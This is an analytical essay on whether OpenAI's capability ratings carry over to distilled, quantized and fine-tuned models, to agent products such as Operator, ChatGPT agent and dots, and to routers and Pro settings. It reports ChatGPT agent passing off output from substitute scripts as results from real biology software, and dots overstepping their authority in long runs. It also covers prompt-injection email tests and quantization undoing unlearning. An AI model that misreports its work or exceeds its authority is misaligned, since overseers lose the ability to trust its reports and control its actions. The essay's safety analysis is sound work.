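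That comparison combines the effect of security training with the effect of a newer base model. Scores on ExploitGym can roughly separate the two. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 30.3%, and Bot Mutiny reports 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. If the test conditions were the same, GPT-5.6 Cyber was less than two points ahead of the general model, and GPT-6 Cyber was more than 16 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer base model seems to have mattered more than the security training, at least on this test.

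Both generations of security model got the same cybersecurity rating as their flagship, High for GPT-5.6 and Critical for GPT-6. Critical is the highest level, so a model tuned from Astra could become much better at attacks without any change in its rating. To tell whether a specialised version of a Critical flagship is more dangerous, readers have to compare test scores and access rules rather than rely on the rating.

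OpenAI tested its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, separately in biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists evaluations for both High and Critical, including all four Critical tests that OpenAI skipped for Luna. This is a sensible use of testing time, because extra training in biology could make a model more capable in that field than its general-purpose relatives.

### Does footnote 6 hold up?

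Under footnote 6 of the framework, a distilled, fine-tuned or quantized version of a model rated below High would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. But few of OpenAI's recent flagships are rated below High, and it is unclear whether the smaller models are derived from them. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra", which would be true of models trained separately and could also be true of distilled ones.

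OpenAI has applied the footnote's reasoning to cases its wording doesn't cover. The footnote mentions only the High threshold, but Luna's exemption concerned Critical and was based on a comparison with a model from the previous generation. OpenAI was also more careful than the footnote requires, because it had test scores for Luna and did not rely on the model's ancestry.

The evidence on distillation partly supports the footnote. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large reasoning model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for the large model, which had 671 billion. The smaller model also scored lower on the science and coding tests that DeepSeek reported for both. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained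 only by reinforcement learning without the large model's examples, scored 47.0% on the mathematics competition.

The teacher outperformed the student, as the footnote assumes, but not by much. The student kept most of the teacher's ability at about a twentieth of its size, so a distilled model's small size alone is no reason to expect it to be far below a threshold that its teacher has crossed. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, which suggests that it shares this concern about copies of its own models.

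A student model doesn't always remain weaker than its teacher, either. DeepSeek found that further reinforcement learning significantly improved its distilled models. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found that students the same size as their teachers outperformed them on image and language tasks. Both results concern ordinary skills rather than dangerous ones, but they give OpenAI a reason to test a distilled model if it has had further training or is about as large as its teacher.

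Quantization is usually safer, because a quantized model should nearly always be about as capable as its parent, or slightly less. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* Storing numbers in an 8-bit floating-point format caused essentially no loss of accuracy, and using well-tuned 8-bit integers reduced it by 1 to 3%.

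One exception involves models whose developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied models trained to forget selected material while remaining useful for everything else. On average, the models retained 21% of that material at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The training had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. For example, if a weight moves from 0.52 to 0.54 and the quantizer rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. A parent model could therefore be below the High threshold and its compressed version above it, even with no further training.

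OpenAI's own updates suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can also raise a model's score on one security test much more than on another. In September, GPT-6 Luna scored 34.2% on SEC-Bench Pro. The October version, for which OpenAI published a card 15 days later, scored 48.5% in the results that Bao reported, while its ExploitBench score rose only from 43.4% to 44.66%. Different test settings might explain part of the SEC-Bench Pro increase. If they don't, a routine update to OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model raised its score for finding browser flaws by more than 14 points, and a developer that checked only ExploitBench would have seen almost no change.

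## Does a model's rating cover the agents and tools built on it?

OpenAI can make a finished model more capable without retraining it, by building a product that gives it a browser, its own computer or a team of subagents. A rating below Critical therefore covers such a product only if OpenAI tested the model with tools at least as good as the product's. A Critical rating is easier to extend to the product, because Critical is the highest level.

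OpenAI's practice has varied. In 2025, it ran at least some new capability tests on each of the four agents below. For dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, it reused two of GPT-6 Astra's ratings and reported no new capability tests.

| Product | Built on | Categories tested on the product | Categories taken over from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | GPT-4o | Biology, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, persuasion |
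| Deep research, February 2025 | An early version of o3 | All four | None |
| o3 Operator, May 2025 | o3 | Biology, as a check | All three |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A new model in the o3 family | All three | None |
| Dots, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None reported | Biology, cybersecurity |

### Operator

Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI built it by training GPT-4o further. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rated it Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories of the 2023 framework, the same ratings as GPT-4o.

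Only half of those ratings came from tests of Operator. OpenAI reasoned that computer use could plausibly affect just two of its evaluations, one on biological tools and one on autonomous replication. It adapted both and ran them on a version of Operator without mitigations.

The biology test checked whether Operator could use outside resources, such as a protein-modelling program or a DNA supplier's website. Operator succeeded 1% of the time. It had to read everything from screenshots, and it often misread long strings of letters such as DNA sequences. OpenAI also published results for three tasks it called representative, and Operator succeeded in 12 of those 30 attempts. That is a much higher rate, so these three tasks were probably easier than the rest.

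The replication test measured whether Operator could acquire money and computing power for itself. OpenAI ran each task ten times, with up to 400 steps per attempt, and then ran the tasks again with more detailed prompts that were meant to work around the agent's weaknesses. These are some of the results:

| Task | Operator | Operator, detailed prompts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 30% | 86% |
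| Find a software access key on a computer | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Set up a simple relay for an AI service, given the key | 20% | 80% | 18% |
| Start a server from a packaged program | 0% | 90% | Not given |
| Rent a powerful machine online | 60% | 80% | Not given |

Operator was much worse than GPT-4o at creating a wallet, even though OpenAI had built it from GPT-4o. When it needed to copy a wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and made mistakes. An agent can therefore be less capable than its underlying model if its harness replaces a tool with a worse one. However, detailed prompts raised one score from 0% to 90%, so a first result in a new harness can be a very poor guide to what the agent can do.

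Operator's Low cybersecurity rating, inherited from its base model, is plausible because Operator reads on-screen text poorly and hacking involves a lot of exact text. But OpenAI justified carrying the rating over by considering only what a browser adds. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach Operator reasoning and error correction, which might help with hacking in any harness. The rating therefore also depended on the assumption that this training had not added much hacking skill, which OpenAI did not defend. The assumption was probably true, since OpenAI had given o1, a model with far more emphasis on reasoning, a Low cybersecurity rating the month before.

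In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model in Operator with a version of o3. In its addendum for the new version, OpenAI (2025) applied o3's "Below High" rating to it in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI gave three reasons: the model had little additional training, had no native access to a terminal or coding environment, and did worse than o3 on biology tests. OpenAI did not publish those biology scores.

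The coding argument is weaker than it looks, because a browser can reach websites that run code. In one January task, Operator had to run a protein program in an online notebook, and with the older model it succeeded in two of ten attempts. It was still reasonable for the new Operator to inherit o3's rating. Anyone who wanted o3 with a coding tool could use o3 itself, so the new Operator gave an attacker few options that o3 didn't already provide.

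### Deep research, with and without the web

Deep research searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced it on February 2, 2025, for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on February 25, the same day it began opening access to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan (Willison, 2025).

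For 23 days, paying customers used a product with no published ratings. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz said this went strongly against the spirit of promises that AI companies had made at the White House and in Seoul to publish safety information about significant new models. He quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who regretted that OpenAI had not even briefly discussed its red teaming. OpenAI later explained that it had run preparedness tests before the Pro launch and used the time before the wider release for further testing. That answers the worry that the product was untested, but not the complaint about disclosure. The missing information was also significant because deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium in cybersecurity, and it was rated Medium in the other three categories too.

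The delayed card was unusually informative about tools because OpenAI tested the same deep research model with and without browsing. These scores are for the launched version, which had its safety training. The model had 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle.

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking puzzles, university level | 55% | 91% |
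| Hacking puzzles, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Troubleshooting published lab protocols | 27% | 28% |
| Questions on hazardous biology | 87% | 90% |
| Fixing real software problems | 68% | 68% |
| Winning a medal in machine-learning competitions | 11% | 11% |

With browsing, the model scored far higher on hacking puzzles but hardly better on other tests. The puzzles were public, however, and in many runs the model had found a crucial step or even the answer in an online write-up. When OpenAI excluded those runs, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional-level ones. The remaining difference between browsing and not browsing was within the margin of error.

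That comparison is imperfect because puzzles with popular write-ups lose more of their runs than obscure ones, which changes the mix of puzzles. Still, it supports OpenAI's conclusion that most of the gain came from looking up answers. The version without browsing already met the indicative threshold for Medium, and at university level it solved nearly three times as many puzzles as o1. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to rate deep research Medium even without web access.

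Whether looking up an answer should count depends on the threat. A write-up of an old puzzle doesn't help anyone find a new flaw in a browser, so OpenAI was right to discount runs that relied on one when it assessed that skill. But a criminal attacking an unpatched system may need only a published exploit. The case for counting lookups is clearer in biology, because the High threshold concerns help with known threats, and much of that help consists of finding and combining scattered publications. OpenAI accepted that browsing had improved the model's performance on its virology test, since the model had found useful background rather than the answers. A biology test should therefore assess the model with web access.

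A change of harness can also make two models' scores hard to compare. OpenAI raised deep research to Medium for model autonomy largely because it scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, 20 points above o1. But OpenAI had tested o1 with an older harness that generated five candidate fixes. From o3-mini onwards it used a harness that let the model edit and debug its work repeatedly, and it presumably used that one for deep research. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the change of harness. The Medium rating still describes what deep research could do, but this calls o1's Low rating into question. If o1 would have scored much higher in the newer harness, OpenAI had underestimated it.

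After deep research launched, Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI should use it when testing any new model, and should have done so with o3-mini, which it had released two days earlier. An attacker could ask deep research for a literature review and then give the review to another model. Testing this way would make assessments more expensive, but it fits the framework's aim of estimating what an adversary could extract. Because attackers can combine products, a new product can make an older model's rating out of date even though the older model hasn't changed.

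### Why ChatGPT agent was High when o3 was not

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that o3 was below High in biology. On July 17, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which belonged to the same model family, as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) applies this decision to "this launch", not to the model. ChatGPT agent was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High under version 2 of the framework.

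More tools, new training and greater caution could each explain part of why ChatGPT agent was rated higher than o3. According to OpenAI (2025), o3 already came with web browsing, Python, and image and file analysis. ChatGPT agent combined the research abilities of deep research with Operator's visual browser. It also had a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. It was a new model with its own training. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and was acting as a precaution.

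OpenAI tested the agent with its refusals removed and found little difference from earlier models. The agent was no better than its predecessors at virology troubleshooting. It had the best score on published lab protocols, but every model scored below the median expert's 42%. The agent fell short of the 80% threshold on tacit knowledge. OpenAI found it about level with o3 in cybersecurity and self-improvement.

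SecureBio saw a clearer difference. Eight of its staff tested the agent through ChatGPT and found it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that benefit from retrieving and analysing many sources. On ten difficult questions that mainly required a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. A model with o3's average success rate, 15% on every question, would get four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which tends to make any other model look better by comparison. The result is suggestive, but the test was too small to justify a rating on its own.

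A change partway through SecureBio's tests may be better evidence. The agent had been carrying out long sequences of searches, reasoning and code, but then it apparently stopped working as an agent and answered after one step of about 15 seconds. It did worse than o3 on the questions SecureBio was using at the time, ten from each of two tests. The simplest explanation is that the same model lost its advantage when it stopped using its tools for long periods, but SecureBio couldn't inspect the cause from outside, so the weights might have changed too. This also shows that tests of a live product can be unreliable, because the product can change during testing.

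Even so, the tools can't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI had also trained the model to use them. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed to test both o3 and the agent's model in both harnesses. If o3 improved as much in the new harness as the agent's model did, the tools were responsible, whereas a much smaller improvement would mean the training was. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison for biology. On a test of short factual questions, o3 with browsing was slightly more accurate than the agent (95.4% to 91.4%), but OpenAI found on manual inspection that the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key.

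The new tools were not yet very reliable. OpenAI asked seven experts to test a version of the agent that rarely refused requests, for three to five hours each. They rated its answers to knowledge questions about as highly as a specialist's, but found it weaker on tasks that required it to act, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults. In one of SecureBio's tasks, the agent couldn't install some biology software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program.

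Tools and the training to use them probably made a real but narrow difference, mostly in research that requires many sources. The rating changed because OpenAI believed its models were already very close to the threshold. It explained that recent capability increases might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold. OpenAI was right to consider small changes together, and its explanation suggests that o3 and ChatGPT agent were much closer in capability than their ratings imply.

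### Astra's Critical rating and the Codex harness

By September 2026 the tools were far more reliable, and OpenAI relied on them for its most serious rating so far, Critical in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the evidence comes from automated benchmarks. The evidence that most closely matches the wording of the threshold comes from lab tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised.

The experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They monitored its work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at the "Ultra" effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents.

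It succeeded against both targets in less than two days each. The experts found that its first success against the browser was on a build without some of the public release's protections, so they had it try again on the official version, where it also succeeded. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

These results describe a model in a harness, and OpenAI gave the rating to the model. That step is valid if the rating means what most of the framework suggests, namely the worst that a capable attacker could do with the weights. Write C(w, h) for the capability of weights w in harness h, with the other settings at their strongest, and H for the set of harnesses that an attacker could use. The capability that matters is then

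C(w) = max C(w, h), taken over every h in H.

C(w) is Critical if Astra reaches the threshold in even one harness in H. The Codex harness certainly belongs in H, because OpenAI sells it. Testing Astra in the Codex harness is better than testing it in a specially built laboratory harness that no attacker could obtain.

The rating doesn't imply that Astra is Critical in every harness, and another set of tests in the card suggests that it may not be. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, in closed environments without access to the public internet. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included serious attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

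OpenAI's case for a Critical rating would have been considerably weaker with only Irregular's results, since both routes to that threshold concern hardened targets. Web access, subagents, time or the choice of targets may explain why OpenAI's own tests gave different results. OpenAI didn't publish runs of the expert-led tests with one agent or without web access, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered.

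Liu and Han's comparisons of coding harnesses are little help in estimating how much dozens of subagents add to a day and a half of security research. Knowing that would help in choosing safeguards. If Astra needed many subagents to succeed, limiting their number would protect people. Similarly, blocking the web would achieve very little if Astra would have done equally well offline.

### Dots

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as agents that take on continuing responsibilities. Each has its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, often passed work to subagents, and had a new setting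 for how long to spend on a job.

The appendix on dots that OpenAI added to the Astra card has a very short capability assessment. In it, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra powers dots and that it treats Astra as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and refers readers to the main card for the tests. OpenAI reports no new capability results there and gives no verdict on AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category, although Astra had a rating in it.

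OpenAI tested how dots behave much more thoroughly. It reran many of its alignment tests in the dots harness or with simulated time budgets of up to a year. It also sent dots 16,600 hostile emails, mixed with twice as many harmless ones, and none of the hostile emails tricked them into leaking data or redirecting payments. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in how they asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its rules in response.

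Some of the tests compare the same model in two harnesses:

| Test | Codex harness | Dots harness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for exploit development and attack exercises blocked | 92% | 92% |
| High-risk cyber activity blocked | 85% | 87.5% |
| Severe misbehaviour in realistic office tasks | Slightly above 0.84% | 0.84% |

The block rates are good evidence that the cyber safeguards still work when Astra runs as a dot. The 2.5-point difference is probably meaningless. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, but if there were 40, the difference would be a single request. OpenAI gives no such comparison for the biology safeguards, even though dots use the same general monitoring system for cyber and biology.

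The third row is a less pure test of the harness, because OpenAI had written stricter confirmation rules for dots and given those rules higher priority than in Codex. But it also shows that the software around a model can make the model safer as well as more capable.

In a new test, OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What a dot was authorised to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work this out from records and context. Dots overstepped their authority more often in longer runs, in 19.7% of those with ten middle tasks compared with 8.6% of those with five. None of the violations was severe. A typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

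A longer run has more opportunities for error, so some increase is inevitable. If every task carried the same independent risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The actual figure was 19.7%, so the risk per task may grow as work accumulates, although OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs, so part of the excess could be chance. Giving dots an explicit reasoning budget improved the result for twelve tasks.

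Astra's weights were the same in the short and long runs, and increasing the amount of work alone roughly doubled the rate of violations. This is a good reason to test dots separately for alignment, as OpenAI did. Longer work might also change their dangerous capabilities.

### Which of Astra's ratings cover dots?

In cybersecurity, Astra's rating clearly covers dots. Astra is already rated Critical, the highest level, so a better harness can't raise the rating and a new cyber test couldn't have changed it. OpenAI had also tested Astra with subagents, web access and many hours of work, which is close to how dots operate.

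The safeguards for dots could still have needed to change, because a product can be more dangerous than the model originally tested and have the same rating. OpenAI addressed this in a separate internal Safeguards Report for dots, which its leadership used to decide that the protections were sufficient. The report was more useful than another test to confirm the rating would have been.

In biology, by contrast, Astra is rated "High, not Critical", so dots could in principle exceed its rating. OpenAI needed only one harness to show that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. To show that Astra is below Critical in biology, it must establish that C(w, h) is below the threshold for every harness in H, including the dots harness and any built later, and no developer can test them all. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that other scaffolding, longer runs or further fine-tuning could reveal behaviour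 beyond what it observed.

There are good reasons to think the verdict holds for dots anyway. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests for Critical capability, and it had useful tools when it took them. In the virus-shell test it had Python, web search and a computer to run code on, and in the test of viral evolution it could use specialised AI models of proteins and genomes. Astra and the two Sol models had nearly identical scores on the virus-shell test, which may mean that the available data limited them more than their tools did. OpenAI also points out that it built dots from existing capabilities and that neither persistence nor teams of agents are new. A determined attacker could have assembled something similar from Astra before September 29.

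But the tests leave two gaps that matter more for dots. One is how well the model would do with more time. SecureBio's results, which OpenAI summarises in the card, show that Astra had improved most at long practical tasks. Astra was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens, at 65.9% against 66.5%, and worse on SecureBio's hardest test of biological knowledge. Yet when SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had seen produce usable protein designs within the time and computing limits of another task, and it might do better with looser limits. Dots can work for longer and delegate to subagents, and OpenAI doesn't mention subagents in its descriptions of the biology tests.

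The other gap is that all four of OpenAI's tests for Critical in biology measure design or prediction, although a model can also reach Critical by completing the production of a threat without human help. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it is studying, but reports no test of it for Astra or dots. Such a test would suit an agent with its own computer and permission to use outside services better than a model in a chat window.

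In January 2025, OpenAI ran a special test of whether Operator could use biological tools and suppliers, because it thought that using a computer might matter. Operator could barely copy a line of text from the screen. Dots are much more capable at the same kind of work, but OpenAI reports no equivalent test for them, and the Operator test makes that omission harder to justify. OpenAI most likely considered the question settled by its tests of Astra, but those tests don't cover buying materials or running equipment.

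The product might matter most in the self-improvement category. OpenAI defines High by comparison with a human research assistant, and an agent that keeps working, remembers its responsibilities and follows up on Slack is much closer to that than the model alone. OpenAI's staff were already using dots, since the company drew on their records to build one of its safety tests. Astra was below High in this category, but it had solved 78% of the problems in OpenAI's research debugging test, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High seven weeks later. Because Astra was so close to High, OpenAI should at least have stated whether it considered dots below High and why.

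The practical consequences were probably minor. For self-improvement, a High rating would mainly have required security controls, which OpenAI had already strengthened because of Astra's cyber rating. In biology, dots had the safeguards for High and still looks well short of Critical. OpenAI could check this with fairly little effort by giving its four design tests several days to run in the dots harness, and by running an updated version of the tool test it once gave Operator.

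## What does a rating mean when a router or an effort setting decides what answers?

ChatGPT can answer the same question with different models, or with one model that works for a second in one case and several minutes in another. An attacker can keep trying until the strongest option answers, so a capability rating has to describe that option rather than the typical answer. OpenAI has mostly followed this principle, but it has the least evidence for the settings that use the most computation, because it often applies results from the standard settings to them without new tests.

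### The parts of GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which in ChatGPT was a system of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, a mini version of each model handled their remaining queries.

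OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, such as when people switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. A question that went to the fast model in August could therefore go to the reasoning model in September, even if OpenAI had changed neither model.

In the card, OpenAI gave each part its own name:

| Part | Role | Preparedness results discussed in the card | Treated as High in biology |
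|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model | None | Not named |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Replaces the fast model after usage limits | None | Not named |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model, also sold directly to developers | All three categories | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | The same reasoning model with more computation per answer | Biology | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Replaces the reasoning model after usage limits, also sold directly to developers | Cybersecurity, and one software test for self-improvement | Not named, but given the same biological safeguards |
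| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers | None | Not named |

OpenAI never gave the routed system its own rating in all three categories. In biology, it wrote that it was treating "this launch" as High, but elsewhere it applied the High designation specifically to gpt-5-thinking. In self-improvement, it rated only gpt-5-thinking, which it placed below High. It came closest to rating "GPT-5" in cybersecurity, where it concluded that the whole "gpt-5 model series" was below High. It based that conclusion on tests of two reasoning models, and it reported no preparedness test with the router switched on.

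Leaving out the fast model was probably safe. OpenAI presented gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, which it had rated Low in biology, and even gpt-5-thinking was only "on the cusp" of High. But this assumes that the fast model is no more capable than the reasoning model in any category, and two results in the card show that the models can't be ranked that simply.

On a test of factual recall without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right, gpt-5-main 46% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. The fast model, gpt-5-main, answered about twice as many questions correctly as the small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, yet OpenAI described biological monitoring only for the reasoning models. The questions were general, and OpenAI's biology tests mostly involve working out what went wrong in an experiment, where reasoning should help more than recall. So OpenAI may well have applied its safeguards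 to the right models, but a biology score for gpt-5-main would have been better evidence of that than its place in the product line.

The other result comes from OpenAI's cyber range, a set of five simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them in 30 attempts at each, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the easier networks twice. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good, both successes would still go to the smaller one about one time in four. The gap was clearer with hints. The smaller model solved that network consistently and was the first OpenAI model to solve a harder one based on an online shop. OpenAI thinks the smaller model probably did better because gpt-5-thinking usually worked for less time.

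ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance of the larger model might therefore have been moved to one that was slightly better at hacking. Both models were still well below High, so the rating was not in doubt. But an evaluator who assumed that the largest model was the strongest would have tested the wrong one.

### Averages and maximums

Suppose a routed system sends 90% of requests to a model that succeeds at some dangerous task 20% of the time, and the other 10% to a model that succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator who tested the system as an ordinary user sees it would measure an average success rate of

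0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%.

A user who can choose the stronger model gets its 60% success rate. GPT-5's users could do this by asking it to think hard, and developers could skip the router. A user with no control over the routing could still repeat the request. Four independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 67% of the time (1 − 0.76⁴).

A user could also try both models. If their successes are independent, at least one succeeds

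1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 68%

of the time. The strongest part that a user can reach therefore sets a minimum for the whole system:

C(system) ≥ max C(part), taken over every part that a user can reach.

How far a combination exceeds that minimum depends on how much the models' abilities overlap. Trying both gives 60% if the weaker model succeeds only where the stronger one does, and 80% if it succeeds only where the stronger one fails. Two independent attempts with the stronger model would do better, at 84%, so the weaker model is worth using only if it can do something that the stronger one can't do by trying again.

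In practice, repeated attempts are far from independent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks when it had five. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52.4% and 71.4%. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, five attempts would have solved 99.6% for GPT-5.5 and 97.6% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error are 13 to 20 points either way, but the shortfall for GPT-5.4 is too large for them to explain. A model fails some tasks however often it tries, and an attacker would do better on those by switching to a model with different weaknesses.

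The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. This is often easy in hacking, because an exploit either gives access or doesn't. Checking an answer in biology may take a laboratory experiment, so ten candidate answers are much less useful than ten candidate exploits. The gap between a routed system and its strongest part is therefore likely to be larger in cybersecurity.

A router could also be designed to keep dangerous requests away from the strongest model. It would then be a safeguard, and the capability rating would still have to describe what the strongest model could do if someone bypassed the router.

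### From a router to a slider

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5's router, or "autoswitcher", was out of action for part of the model's first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). In a longer extract that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also promised to adjust which questions went to each of the two models, show more clearly which one was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually.

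OpenAI soon let users bypass the router. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*, people had complained that the automatic choice was opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI temporarily raised the limit for the reasoning model to 3,000 messages a week. ChatGPT switched to the mini version only after a user reached that limit, so someone planning an attack could still have used the reasoning model extensively.

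In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing routing based on a message's topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that messages on sensitive and emotional topics might go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with more care. The switch applied to single messages, so one conversation could contain replies from two models.

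On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Their questions went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described as the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

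When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one. It did so for paying users on August 6, 2026, nearly a year later. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would now give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set the effort. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button that gave the model more time.

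A capability rating is easier to interpret with an effort slider than with a router. For a router, a reader needs to know which models it can choose and whether OpenAI tested each of them. A slider always uses the same weights, so a test at the highest setting covers the lower ones unless more effort makes the model worse at the task.

### Why the router matters more for everyday safety

A capability rating depends on the best performance a user can get, so a change in routing doesn't affect it as long as users can still reach the strongest part of the system. For example, the launch-day failure made GPT-5 worse for ordinary users, but a developer could still call gpt-5-thinking directly, so the failure gave OpenAI no reason to lower any rating.

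Everyday safety is usually an average over the answers that people receive, and the routing affects that average directly. In one of the jailbreak tests in the GPT-5 card, with prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. If a router sent such prompts at random, the overall rate would depend on the share that went to the reasoning model:

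| Share sent to gpt-5-thinking | Unsafe answers | Strongest part that a user can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | gpt-5-thinking |
| 50% | 3.6% | gpt-5-thinking |
| 90% | 1.1% | gpt-5-thinking |

The real router did not choose at random, and these prompts were deliberately hostile, so the figures don't estimate how often GPT-5 gave unsafe answers in normal use. They do show that the rate could have fallen by more than four-fifths without any change to either model. OpenAI published safety scores for each model separately, so the scores stay valid when the routing changes. To work out an average for the whole system, readers would also need each model's share of traffic, which OpenAI kept changing by retraining the router.

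A new routing rule can still affect capability if it gives users access to a component they couldn't reach before, or a new way to combine components. When two models take turns in one conversation, the second works from what the first has written. An attacker might get an outline from the model that refuses less and details from the model that knows more. OpenAI reported no preparedness test of such mixed conversations for GPT-5. The omission probably mattered little, because anyone could already copy text from one model to another.

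### Pro settings

OpenAI can sell the same weights at several levels of effort. A model can reason for longer, or it can follow several lines of reasoning at once, which it typically compares or combines before replying. OpenAI calls the second method parallel test-time compute and has used it for its Pro settings since at least GPT-5.

OpenAI was more explicit about gpt-5-thinking-pro than it had been about o1 pro. It considered gpt-5-thinking's results on ordinary safety tests "strong proxies" and did not repeat those tests on Pro. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology with or without the Pro setting. It also ran its biology tests on Pro, because extra computation can raise some scores and the model was close to the threshold.

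OpenAI was right to test Pro in biology, but testing mattered least there, because the High rating would have covered a stronger setting anyway. The cybersecurity and self-improvement ratings are below High and would not cover a stronger setting, but OpenAI discusses no results for Pro in either category.

This gap was minor because the margins were wide. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that gpt-5-thinking solved none of its four hard challenges, and the model scored 2% on a test of research problems that had each delayed a team at OpenAI by more than a day. OpenAI also counted a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, which made some allowance for extra computation. A Pro setting that only picked the best of 12 attempts could not have beaten that score, but one that combined ideas from several failed attempts could have.

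OpenAI used similar wording in its April 2026 GPT-5.5 card, writing that it generally treats the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro", except where it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) described the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as "vastly larger allocations of compute".

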